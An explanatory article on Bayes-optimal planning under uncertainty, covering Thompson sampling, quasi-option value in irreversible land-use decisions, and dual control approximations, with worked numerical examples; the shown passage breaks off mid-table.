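# How Thompson sampling and other tractable Bayesian approximations misvalue information and reversibility

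## What would a perfect Bayesian planner compute, and why is it out of reach?

Bayesian reinforcement learning studies how an agent should act in an environment it only partly knows, when it can assign probabilities to what that environment might be like and revise them as it learns. The exact solution is the plan with the highest expected reward, counting everything the agent may learn along the way. Hardly anyone can compute that plan outside toy problems, so people use approximations. One of the oldest is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The agent draws one possible environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were the real one, updates the probabilities, and repeats.

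Approximations of this kind need little computation and often work well, but they can misjudge the value of information and the value of being able to undo an action. The exact plan is the standard for measuring both errors.

### Planning in a known environment

The standard model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. At each step the agent observes the state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state. In the running example of *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), the agent is an online shop. The state covers the customer's features and the contents of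 the cart, the action is the next product to suggest, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward one step ahead by γ, two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted total that the best policy earns from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

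$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The best action is the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and average value of the next state. When the transition probabilities P and rewards r are known, a computer can start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until they converge.

### Planning in an unknown one

Now suppose the agent has only a collection of candidate MDPs, with a prior probability p(M) for each. After a history h of states, actions and rewards, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, $p(M\mid h)\propto p(h\mid M)\,p(M)$. Each candidate's probability rises or falls according to how well it predicted the history.

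To define an exact plan here, one puts the agent's experience into the state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, pair the physical state s with the whole history h, which gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The real environment remains unknown, but the rules of this enlarged problem do not. From ⟨s, h⟩ the agent can work out how likely each next observation is, by averaging the candidates' predictions with the posterior as weights. It also knows exactly how each observation would extend the history. So the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with known rules, and it has a Bellman equation of its own. With uncertain rewards included, it reads:

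$$V^*(s,h)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M\mid h)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(r,s')\sim M(s,a)}\Big[\,r+\gamma\,V^*(s',\,h\,a\,r\,s')\,\Big]$$

For each action, the planner considers every environment that is still possible and every result the action might have in each one. It adds the reward to the value of the next state, with that result included in the history. It then averages these sums by probability and chooses the action with the highest average. The longer history matters because the second V* contains its own maximum, taken under the updated posterior. The plan made today therefore already includes the planner's reactions to what it learns tomorrow.

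A policy that attains this value is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected return under the prior, including any gains from learning. Planning over physical states and beliefs together is called Bayes-adaptive planning, and recent work such as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still starts from this formulation. Some versions track the posterior instead of the history, which is equivalent because the posterior contains all the information the history provides about the environment. The policy is optimal only relative to the prior, so an agent whose prior gives the true environment zero probability can solve the equation perfectly and still do badly.

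### A caterpillar and two plants

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating brings a sure reward of 21 per step. It can also crawl to a nearby bush, but each crawl between the two plants brings a reward of −5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food source in the area, so eating from the bush brings nothing with probability 0.9 and 150 per step with probability 0.1. The caterpillar can find out which only by trying it. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

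Staying on the weed is worth 21 × 20 = 420. The caterpillar learns nothing by staying, so if staying is the right choice now, it will be the right choice at every later step.

The alternative is to crawl over and take one bite. If there is food, the caterpillar stays, and from that bite on it collects 150 × 20 = 3,000. If there is none, it has wasted a bite, pays 5 to crawl back, and eats weed from then on. Counted from the moment of the bite, that is worth −5γ + 420γ², or about 374. The whole plan comes to

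$$-5+0.95\,\big(0.1\times 3000+0.9\times 374\big)\approx 600.$$

So the caterpillar should go, even though the trip will probably be a waste. The plan is worth 600 only because the caterpillar's next move depends on what it learns from the bite. A policy like this must, as Lidayan and colleagues put it, "plan through its own learning". Going to the bush and staying there whatever it holds is worth only 280, less than the 420 for never leaving the weed.

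In a closed-loop plan, later actions may depend on what the agent learns in between, such as going to a bush, tasting, and returning if the bush is empty. An open-loop plan averages over present uncertainty but assumes that the agent will learn nothing more.

With the same numbers, the trip is worth making at any chance of food above roughly 3% if the caterpillar can return, but the chance must exceed about 15% if it can't. The bush, the food and the information from the first bite are the same in both cases. The thresholds differ only because a caterpillar that can return can act on bad news by going back.

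The best plan also depends on the discount factor. Below about 0.82, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays put and never finds out what is in the bush. This is still the right choice, because future rewards count for too little to make finding out worth the delay.

A Bayes-optimal planner can still do worse than one that knows the truth. A caterpillar that knew from birth which world it lived in would average about 662, roughly 62 more than the Bayes-optimal caterpillar, which has to find out. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point with a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to test the surface, which slows the first run.

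### No separate term for information or reversibility

The Bayes-adaptive equation contains no separate reward for learning. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, stress that Bayesian decision theory values a reduction in uncertainty only by the future reward it makes possible. An observation can have value because the agent picks its best action after seeing the result. On average, this earns at least as much as picking the best action beforehand, and the difference is the value of the observation. If the observation could not change any later choice, the difference is zero, and a perfect planner would not give up any reward to make it. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, note that the Bayesian planner never labels an action as "explore" or "exploit"; observers attach those words afterwards.

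Reversibility enters the calculation in the same way. An irreversible step leaves fewer actions to maximize over later, and removing actions cannot raise the maximum. In an invented example, a landowner can develop a plot in either of two periods. Development yields +5 per period if conditions are good (probability 0.6) and −6 per period if they are bad, and it cannot be undone. Waiting yields 0. The owner learns which conditions hold before the second period, whether or not the plot has been developed, and there is no discounting.

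Developing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Waiting, then developing only if conditions prove good, is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the perfect planner waits.

Now let the owner undo the development for free before the second period. Developing at once then brings an expected 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 in the first period, and 3 in the second, since the owner keeps the development only if conditions are good. The total is 3.6, and the perfect planner develops. Irreversibility therefore takes 2.4 off the value of developing at once, which is exactly the loss of 6 that the owner would otherwise avoid in the bad case, times its probability of 0.4. No one had to tell the planner to dislike irreversible steps. (Economists have a name for the worth of learning given that an option stays open, quasi-option value.)

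In this example, the planner values the ability to reverse development only because the owner will learn something that could make reversal attractive. If the owner never learned the truth, development would have a positive expected payoff in both periods, so the owner would have no reason to undo it, and the ability to do so would add nothing to the 1.2. An approximation that mishandles future learning can therefore misvalue reversibility too, even if it models perfectly which steps are reversible.

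One can still split the exact value into parts after computing it. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of opportunity at ⟨s, h⟩ as $V^*(s,h_0)$, where $h_0$ is the initial history. This is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. They define the value of information as the remainder, $V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)$. The two parts sum to $V^*(s,h)$, which the planner already has, so adding either one to the objective would count it twice.

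### Why exact solution fails

Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, combined a physical state with what they called an "information pattern" and gave the recurrence that links one stage to the next. The value in their equation depends on an entire probability distribution. They wrote that this "effectively prevents" a computational solution for realistic models.

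They got around it by finding cases in which a few numbers summarise the distribution. If a disturbance takes the value 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, for example, the agent only has to remember how often it has seen each. Lidayan and colleagues trace the Bayes-adaptive MDP to this paper and to work by Martin in 1967. The discrete-state version that most later authors cite comes from *Optimal learning*, Duff's (2002) doctoral thesis on computational procedures for the problem.

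Compact summaries help, but the number of situations to plan for still grows exponentially, because each possible observation leads to a different history, which branches again at the next step. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number of reachable augmented states after t steps at $|S|^t$, where |S| is the number of physical states and any state can follow any other. With ten physical states, that makes $10^{20}$ augmented states after twenty steps, while an ordinary MDP of the same size has ten states however long the agent acts.

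Rounding the beliefs to a grid still leaves too much to compute. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, analyse a version of the problem with a finite list of candidate MDPs and a finite grid of posteriors. The computation needed to solve it exactly is proportional to the product of the numbers of physical states, grid points, actions, possible next states, candidates and time steps. With only ten candidates and probabilities in multiples of 5%, the grid has about ten million points.

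Each step also needs an average over the whole posterior, which is an integral when the candidates form a continuum. For simple priors, the integral has a closed form. With independent unknown transition probabilities and a Dirichlet prior (a standard prior over such probabilities), the predicted chance of a next state is its count divided by the total count. Richer models usually have no such formula. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) still describes both obtaining the belief and planning with it as typically intractable.

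Some problems are exceptions. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, point to bandit processes, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among independent options and can find the optimal choice by computing a number called the Gittins index for each option separately. Problems in which uncertainty vanishes quickly are also easier, since Arumugam and Singh observe that only an ordinary MDP remains once the agent has identified the environment. The caterpillar's problem can be worked out in half a page because one bite resolves all the uncertainty. For the general case, Wang and colleagues report that no efficient method can compute the optimal strategy, or even approximate it with a guarantee. Searching a sampled part of the tree comes closer to the optimal strategy than most shortcuts, but it takes considerable computation.

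### Four ways to simplify

Most practical methods replace the hard-to-compute term in the equation, the value of the next state given the longer history, in one of four ways.

- Ignore future learning. The planner holds today's posterior fixed throughout the plan. *EUBRL* (2025) describes the resulting problem as the mean MDP, an ordinary MDP with averaged transitions and rewards. The agent still updates after each real observation and plans again, but no plan anticipates the update.
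- Assume that learning comes free. The planner supposes that the true environment will reveal itself after the next action, whatever that action is, and averages the values that a fully informed agent would then obtain.
- Plan for one environment. Thompson sampling draws it at random from the posterior. Optimistic methods take the most favourable environment that the evidence still allows, or get a similar effect by adding a bonus for uncertainty.
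- Replace the value of learning with a score. The planner estimates each action's reward without looking ahead to later beliefs, and then takes into account a separate measure of how informative the action is. One such measure is the expected gain from discovering the action's exact value.

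## What is quasi-option value, and when does it change a decision?

Someone who leaves a valley wild this year can still mine it next year, but no one can turn a mine back into wilderness, and research in the meantime may show that the wilderness was worth more than anyone thought. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a planner who ignores the chance to learn before an irreversible choice undervalues leaving the land alone. They called the value the planner overlooks quasi-option value. Claude Henry described the same bias that year as the "irreversibility effect".

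Cost-benefit analysts often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare totals. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) counts himself among the generations of analysts who have done so. Averaging does no harm when no choice remains, but it is a mistake when one does, because it ignores what the decision-maker will learn before choosing.

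The prefix "quasi" distinguishes this value from an older "option value", the premium a risk-averse person might pay for continued access to a place. Quasi-option value exists even for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected returns.

### Closed loop minus open loop

Suppose an owner leaves a plot alone in the first period and picks an action a (develop or preserve) in the second. The second-period payoff u(a, θ) depends on an unknown fact θ. Then

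$$\text{quasi-option value}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the closed-loop value, where the owner learns θ before choosing. The second is the open-loop value, where the owner must choose based on the averages. The first-period payoff is the same in both cases, so it cancels.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) show in *Option Value* that the difference is never negative, because by Jensen's inequality the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

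If the owner develops irreversibly in the first period, no second-period choice remains for learning to improve, so the open-loop and closed-loop values of developing are equal. Ignoring future learning lowers the apparent value of waiting but not that of developing, which biases the decision toward the irreversible act.

### The land example at every probability

The landowner in the previous section gains 5 per period from irreversible development if conditions are good and loses 6 if they are bad, and learns which is true before the second period. Now let the probability of good conditions be p instead of 0.6.

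Developing at once earns an average of 5p − 6(1 − p) = 11p − 6 per period, or 22p − 12 over both periods. An open-loop owner who waits expects to develop in the second period if the average payoff is positive, and so values waiting at the larger of 11p − 6 and 0. A closed-loop owner expects to use the news to decide, developing in the second period only in the good case, and so values waiting at 5p.

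| p | Develop now | Wait, open loop | Wait, closed loop | Quasi-option value | Open-loop choice | Bayes-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | wait | wait |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | develop | wait |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | develop | wait |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 4 | 1.2 | develop | develop |

The open-loop owner develops whenever the average payoff is positive, since two periods of a positive average beat one. The average is positive when p exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55. The Bayes-optimal owner develops only when 22p − 12 exceeds 5p, so p must be above 12/17, or about 0.71. Between these thresholds, the open-loop owner develops land that should have been left undeveloped. The expected loss is 12 − 17p, which is largest just above p = 6/11, at about 2.7, and falls to 1.8 at p = 0.6.

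For p above 6/11, quasi-option value is 5p − (11p − 6) = 6(1 − p), which is the loss of 6 in the bad case multiplied by the probability of that case. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, interprets it the same way, as the expected loss in states of the world where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if that were possible.

When p is below 6/11, the formula changes to 5p. The open-loop plan is then never to develop, and learning adds a gain of 5 if conditions turn out good, because the owner can drop that plan. So quasi-option value is always the smaller of 5p and 6(1 − p). As p increases, it rises from zero to a peak of about 2.7 at p = 6/11, then falls back to zero. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) finds the same tent shape in a model of investment, where quasi-option value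 equals the smaller of the prices of two options, one to buy and one to sell. News is worth most when the owner would otherwise be indifferent about what to do in the second period.

Quasi-option value changes the decision only when the open-loop owner prefers to develop and quasi-option value exceeds the margin of that preference. At p = 0.5, quasi-option value is 2.5, higher than at p = 0.6, but the open-loop owner waits anyway because development has a negative average payoff. When the news arrives, the owner makes a new plan and collects the full 2.5 without having counted on it. At p = 0.6, the open-loop owner prefers development by 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and quasi-option value is 2.4, so the choice changes to waiting. The choice also changes at p = 0.7, where quasi-option value is 1.8 and the margin is 1.7. At p = 0.8, quasi-option value is 1.2 and the margin is 2.8, so it is too small to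 justify giving up the first period's income.

In the 1980s, the economist A. Myrick Freeman appeared to deny that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be positive or negative. At p = 0.8 in the land example, the net benefit of waiting is 4 − 5.6 = −1.6, while quasi-option value is +1.2. Developing at once can therefore be right even when it is irreversible and better information is coming, which Arrow and Fisher had never denied.

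Fisher and Hanemann (1989) work through a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Breeders might use it to create a perennial crop. In the calculation, preservation has a 25% chance of yielding any benefit from this source, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. Although the expected future benefits of development are far larger than those of preservation ($3.111 billion against $0.763 billion), the option value is still $328 million. The land should therefore stay undeveloped unless the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. An analyst who ignored future research would develop the land if the current benefits of development were larger by any amount.

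### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Economists who study business investment use a similar name for a different quantity. In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck value the option to postpone a project as the best expected value when the investor can wait and learn, minus the best expected value when the investor must choose now or never. With p = 0.6 in the land example, this option is worth 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, while the quasi-option value is 2.4.

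*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains how quasi-option value differs from the Dixit–Pindyck value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the owner waits, so its baseline is an owner who waits without learning, worth 0.6 here. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of being able to wait, given that the owner will learn. It is measured against an owner who must decide today and develops, worth 1.2.

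The two values also lead to different decision rules. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value is enough to show that the owner should wait. To use quasi-option value, the owner also needs what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to develop later even if no news comes. The owner should develop now only if the ordinary net present value of doing so is higher than the simple option value and quasi-option value added together. At p = 0.6, the net present value is 1.2 and the sum is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0, so the owner should wait. Leaving out the simple option value can reverse the answer. At p = 0.7, the net present value of 3.4 exceeds the quasi-option value of 1.8, which seems to favour developing, but adding the simple option value of 1.7 brings the total to 3.5, so waiting is narrowly better.

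Fisher argued in a 1997 paper that the two option values are equivalent. The argument subtracts one maximum from another, each taken over developing now and waiting, and cancels the terms for developing now. That step is valid only if waiting is worth more than developing now both with and without learning. In the land example, waiting is worth more only with learning, so the true difference is 3 − 1.2, whereas the cancellation would give 3 − 0.6. Mensink and Requate corrected the claim in 2005, and *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* notes that Fisher conceded.

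The same 2015 paper applies both definitions to an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. Widgets sell for 200 now and, from next period on, will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Investing at once is worth 600, committing today to invest next period is worth about 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth about 773. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore about 173 and the quasi-option value about 227. As with the land at p = 0.6, an investor who ignored the chance to learn the future price would build too soon.

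### The value of information in the whole problem

Quasi-option value is also easy to confuse with the ordinary value of information, which for the whole problem is the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without it. The two plans may take different first steps. At p = 0.6, the value of information is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is also what the open-loop owner loses by developing.

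The abstract of *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information, which leaves the direction of the bound unclear. Fisher and Hanemann show in a paper from the same year that quasi-option value is equal to or greater than the value of information in the whole problem. An owner who expects no news would develop for 1.2 rather than wait for an expected 0.6, so news adds less when compared with developing than when compared with waiting. The gap between quasi-option value and the value of information is wider at p = 0.8, because the owner develops at once with or without the prospect of news. The value of information in the whole problem is then zero, and quasi-option value is 1.2.

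The 2015 finance paper says that Hanemann got this bound wrong, but it treats the value of information and the Dixit–Pindyck value as the same thing. The two are equal in the land example, but they differ if developing in the first period costs an extra 2. Developing at once is then worth −0.8, so an owner who must decide now or never gets 0, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 3 − 0 = 3. An owner who can wait but expects no news still plans to develop in the second period, for 0.6, so the value of information is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, the same as the quasi-option value. The Dixit–Pindyck value can exceed quasi-option value, but the value of information in the whole problem cannot.

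### What has to be true

According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, this correction requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Changing one condition at a time in the land example shows what each contributes.

Without uncertainty, p is 0 or 1 and quasi-option value is zero.

*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) gives a fuller definition of quasi-option value that shows the role of irreversibility. It is the value of information to an owner who has preserved the land, minus the value of the same information to an owner who has developed it. If development is irreversible, information is worth nothing to the owner who has developed, so this definition reduces to the earlier one. If the owner can undo development for free, information is worth 2.4 at p = 0.6 whether the land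 has been preserved or developed. Quasi-option value is then zero, and the open-loop owner is right to develop.

Development may also be reversible at a cost. If undoing it costs c, for any c up to 6, developing at once is worth 3.6 − 0.4c, because the owner pays c only in the bad case. Waiting is better once c exceeds 1.5, so above that cost the open-loop owner goes wrong even if the land can be restored.

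The news also has to arrive before the second-period decision, because it is worth nothing after that. Waiting can still be the better choice when the news might not arrive in time. If it arrives in time with probability q, waiting is worth 0.6 + 2.4q, which exceeds the 1.2 from developing at once whenever q is above one quarter.

Finally, the news must be able to change what the owner does. Suppose a report could only move the probability of good conditions from 0.60 to either 0.58 or 0.62. Both are above 6/11, so the owner would develop in the second period either way, and quasi-option value is zero even though the owner has learned something. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds the same condition in a model of resource extraction over many periods. In that model, the prospect of better information makes a planner more cautious only if some possible messages would lead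 to more extraction and others would rule it out.

These results are clearest when the owner must develop everything or nothing. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) reports Hanemann's result that the prospect of learning doesn't always reduce first-period development if the owner can develop any fraction of the land. Preserving a little more land makes later information more useful but also has a cost, and without further assumptions either can be larger. Graham-Tomasi's 1993 paper proves that the prospect of learning does reduce early extraction in a broad class of problems where each additional unit of the resource is worth less than the one before.

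### When only development reveals the truth

So far, the owner has learned the truth for free and without doing anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which development generates the information. One of their examples of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where a company drills into a field to find out whether it is worth exploiting. The caterpillar in the previous section also depended on acting to learn, because it had to go to the bush and taste it. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is the better model for most conservation decisions. Botanists, for example, can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest.

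If the plot is indivisible and only developing it reveals the conditions, the owner learns nothing by waiting. At p = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6 and developing is worth 1.2, so the owner should develop, and the open-loop plan is correct. Developing does reveal the conditions, but too late for the owner to use the information.

If the land can be divided, the owner can develop part of it as a trial. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, showed in 1984 that if information comes only from development, the owner should develop at least a small part. Freeman assumed that developing any amount, however small, reveals everything. Suppose instead that the trial needs a tenth of the land. At p = 0.6, the trial plot is worth 0.12 on average. The owner can wait for the result before deciding what to do with the rest, which is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The total is 2.82, far more than the owner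 can get by developing everything or nothing.

The open-loop owner can now make the opposite mistake. At p = 0.5, development loses money on average, so this owner leaves the land alone, never learns whether conditions are good, and earns nothing. The trial plot loses 0.1 on average, but its result lets the owner develop the other nine tenths only if conditions are good, which is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the trial as a whole is worth 2.15. The Bayes-optimal owner therefore carries out the trial for any p between about 0.18 and 12/17, including at p = 0.5, even though it is irreversible and the plot itself loses money on average there. Ignoring future learning makes a planner too ready to take an irreversible step when information arrives by itself, but it can also make the planner too reluctant when information comes only from acting.

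How much land the owner should develop at first depends on how much development it takes to learn something. Attanasi and Montesano assume that the chance of learning rises in proportion to the area developed. Suppose that in the land example p = 0.6, the owner has no other source of information, and is certain to learn only by developing the whole plot. Under their model, the owner should develop 62.5% of the plot immediately, a plan worth about 1.54. An owner who could learn nothing from development would develop the whole plot, for a value of 1.2, so the prospect of learning leaves 37.5% of the land undeveloped at first.

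"Testing value" is the additional value of being able to learn from development when information may also arrive without it. It is never negative, but it can lead to more preservation or less. Suppose the information has a 20% chance of arriving without development, and development can raise this by up to 50 percentage points, in proportion to the area developed. If the owner couldn't learn from development, the best choice would be to develop the whole plot, but with testing it is to develop 55%. If the chance of the information arriving without development is 50% instead, an owner who couldn't test would leave the whole plot undeveloped and wait. An owner who can test develops a quarter of it, because the better chance of learning is worth more than the risk to that quarter.

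Trials can also show whether a step is reversible. Fisher and Krutilla cite a 1976 result by Viscusi and Zeckhauser that some development can be optimal as a way to find this out.

But a trial is useful only if its effects stay small and show up before the larger decision. Fisher and Krutilla point out that no one can partition the atmosphere to run an experiment on part of it. They also cite chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Most of the gas escapes only after people scrap the equipment, and the resulting skin cancers appear later still. By the time such an experiment showed results, much of the damage would already be on its way.

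## What goes wrong when a planner ignores future learning, or assumes it is free?

An owner who develops a trial plot earns or loses money on it and also learns what to do with the rest of the land. Control engineers have studied such actions since 1960, when A. A. Feldbaum began to publish on what he called dual control. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the same idea as Bayesian reinforcement learning, because a dual controller takes account of future observations as well as past ones. Exact dual control is intractable for most systems, so engineers also turned to approximations. Even a problem with a single unknown number shows what those approximations leave out.

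### Certainty equivalence and caution

Suppose that one number, x, describes a system and should stay at zero, like a ship's distance from its course. At each step the controller chooses an input u, and the next state is

$$x'=ax+bu+\text{noise}.$$

The controller knows a but not b, the strength of the system's response to the input. Each step incurs a penalty of $x'^2+Uu^2$, where U sets the penalty on effort. If the controller knew b, the best input would be $-abx/(U+b^2)$, but it has only a normal belief about b, with mean μ and variance σ².

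A certainty-equivalent controller puts the mean in place of b and otherwise ignores the uncertainty. A cautious controller minimises the expected cost, which depends on the average of b². That average is μ² + σ², so the variance enters the denominator and the controller acts less:

$$u_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2}\qquad\qquad u_{\text{cautious}}=-\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

In Klenske and Hennig's numerical example, a = 1, U = 1, the noise has variance 0.1, and the belief about b has mean 1 and variance 10. The true b is 2. Starting from x = 1, the formulas give:

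| Controller | Input | Expected cost of the step | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.10 | 10 |
| Cautious | −0.08 | 1.02 | 5.9 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −0.50 | 3.10 | 0.4 |

By the controller's own belief, certainty equivalence is much worse than doing nothing, because the true b could easily be 4 or −2, and an input suited to b = 1 would then overshoot or push the state the wrong way. Here it is lucky, since with b = 2 an input of −0.5 takes the state to zero, apart from noise. The large input also makes the effect of b easier to distinguish from the noise, so the certainty-equivalent controller learns a lot, though only by accident. The cautious controller avoids this risk but learns much less.

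### The turn-off phenomenon

The cautious controller does even less when uncertainty is higher. If the variance is 1,000 instead of 10, its input shrinks to about −0.001, and observing the result reduces the variance by only about 1%. The variance is therefore almost as high at the next step, and the input is again close to zero. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

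If the mean of the controller's belief about b is exactly zero, neither direction of push looks better than the other, so the controller chooses u = 0. The next state then does not depend on b, so observing it leaves the belief unchanged, and the controller chooses zero again, however far x has drifted.

*Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a lecture from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, presents turn-off as a loop in which weak control yields little information, so uncertainty rises and control weakens further. The uncertainty can rise only if b is changing. In the formulas above, if the mean is 0.1 and x is near 1, a single observation can never reduce the variance by more than 0.1, however large it is. If b drifts enough to add more than 0.1 to the variance at each step, the variance keeps growing and the controller's input fades towards zero. The lecture therefore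 recommends cautious control for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and not for ones whose parameters vary over time.

Cautious control is optimal at the last step of a plan, when no later decision can use what the controller learns, but using it at every step is a mistake.

A dual controller looks further ahead, so it may choose an input partly to learn from the result, which engineers call probing. Suppose its belief about b has mean zero and variance 10, the state starts at 1, and two steps remain. With no input, the expected total cost is 2.30. An input of 0.1 or −0.1 raises the expected cost of the first step from 1.10 to 1.21. But the controller learns enough about b from the result to cut the expected cost of the second step from 1.20 to about 0.86, so the total falls to about 2.07.

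Klenske and Hennig estimate the two-step cost by sampling and find the same shape, with the lowest-cost first inputs on either side of zero. They also approximate dual control for longer problems, and their approximation had a lower average cost than certainty equivalence in all four of their simulations. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes a simpler remedy, which is to add to the loss a term that reflects the quality of the parameter estimates.

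### Developing too soon

In the land example at p = 0.6, a mean-model planner treats the average payoff of 0.6 per period as certain. Like the open-loop owner, it develops at once, choosing a plan worth 1.2 over one worth 3.0.

In the control problem, accounting for the uncertainty changed the input because the cost contained b². The owner's expected payoff has no squared term, so the spread between +5 and −6 matters only if the owner can respond to the outcome later. An owner can therefore average over the uncertainty correctly and still develop too soon. Updating the plan in the second period doesn't help, because the land is already developed by then.

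Another kind of certainty-equivalent planner plans for the most probable environment instead of the average one. At p = 0.6, it assumes conditions are good and develops. It also develops at p = 0.52, where developing is worth −0.56 on average and waiting for the news is worth 2.6.

A similar mistake turns up in current AI agents. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares an agent before and after training on tasks in which it must inspect items and divide a fixed budget among them over several periods. In one case, the untrained agent recognised that it needed to inspect and that one item would be valuable late on, but it committed before it had finished inspecting and ran out of money before that item reached its peak. The trained agent inspected everything and then made a single plan for all the periods. The untrained agent's loss is of the same kind, though the case doesn't establish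 that it was computing anything like an open-loop plan.

### Never trying anything

The cautious controller makes the opposite mistake, like the open-loop owner who turned down the trial plot at p = 0.5.

This can also happen in the land example when nothing is irreversible. Suppose the owner can undo development for free, but only developing reveals the conditions, and p = 0.5. The first period of development loses 0.5 on average. The owner then keeps the development only if conditions are good, which is worth an average of 2.5 per period. Trying development is therefore worth 2.0 over two periods and 22 over ten.

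The open-loop owner sees only a negative average and leaves the land alone in every period. An open-loop caterpillar likewise never leaves its weed. In both cases the planner's model may correctly represent the step as reversible, but the option to go back adds no value because the open-loop plan doesn't account for new information that could make going back attractive.

### Assuming that the truth will come out

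The opposite shortcut is to assume that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. It comes from work on partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent has to infer the state from imperfect observations. One can treat an unknown environment as a POMDP by making its identity a hidden part of the state that never changes.

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced the method now called QMDP. The planner first solves each candidate environment M as if it were known. This gives $Q^*_M(s,a)$, the value of taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly in M. It then averages these values over the posterior and picks the action with the highest average:

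$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(s,h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M\mid h)}\big[Q^*_M(s,a)\big]$$

Only the present action has to suit all the candidate environments at once, because the method assumes that every later action will be the best one for the real environment. The method takes little computation, since it only requires solving ordinary MDPs.

Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows that several such shortcuts differ only in the information they use to choose the best later action. The exact planner chooses it after each observation, using its updated belief. The open-loop planner chooses it before any observation arrives, so its value is never above the exact one. QMDP chooses it separately for each possible true state, so its value is never below the exact one.

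In the land example at p = 0.6, QMDP values waiting at 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and developing at 1.2, so it rightly waits. The truth really does come out before the second period, and QMDP's assumption is correct. Now suppose instead that no news ever comes. QMDP's values don't change, because nothing in its formula depends on what the owner will observe:

| Action at p = 0.6 | Open loop | QMDP | True value if news comes | True value if none comes |
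|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop, irreversibly | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
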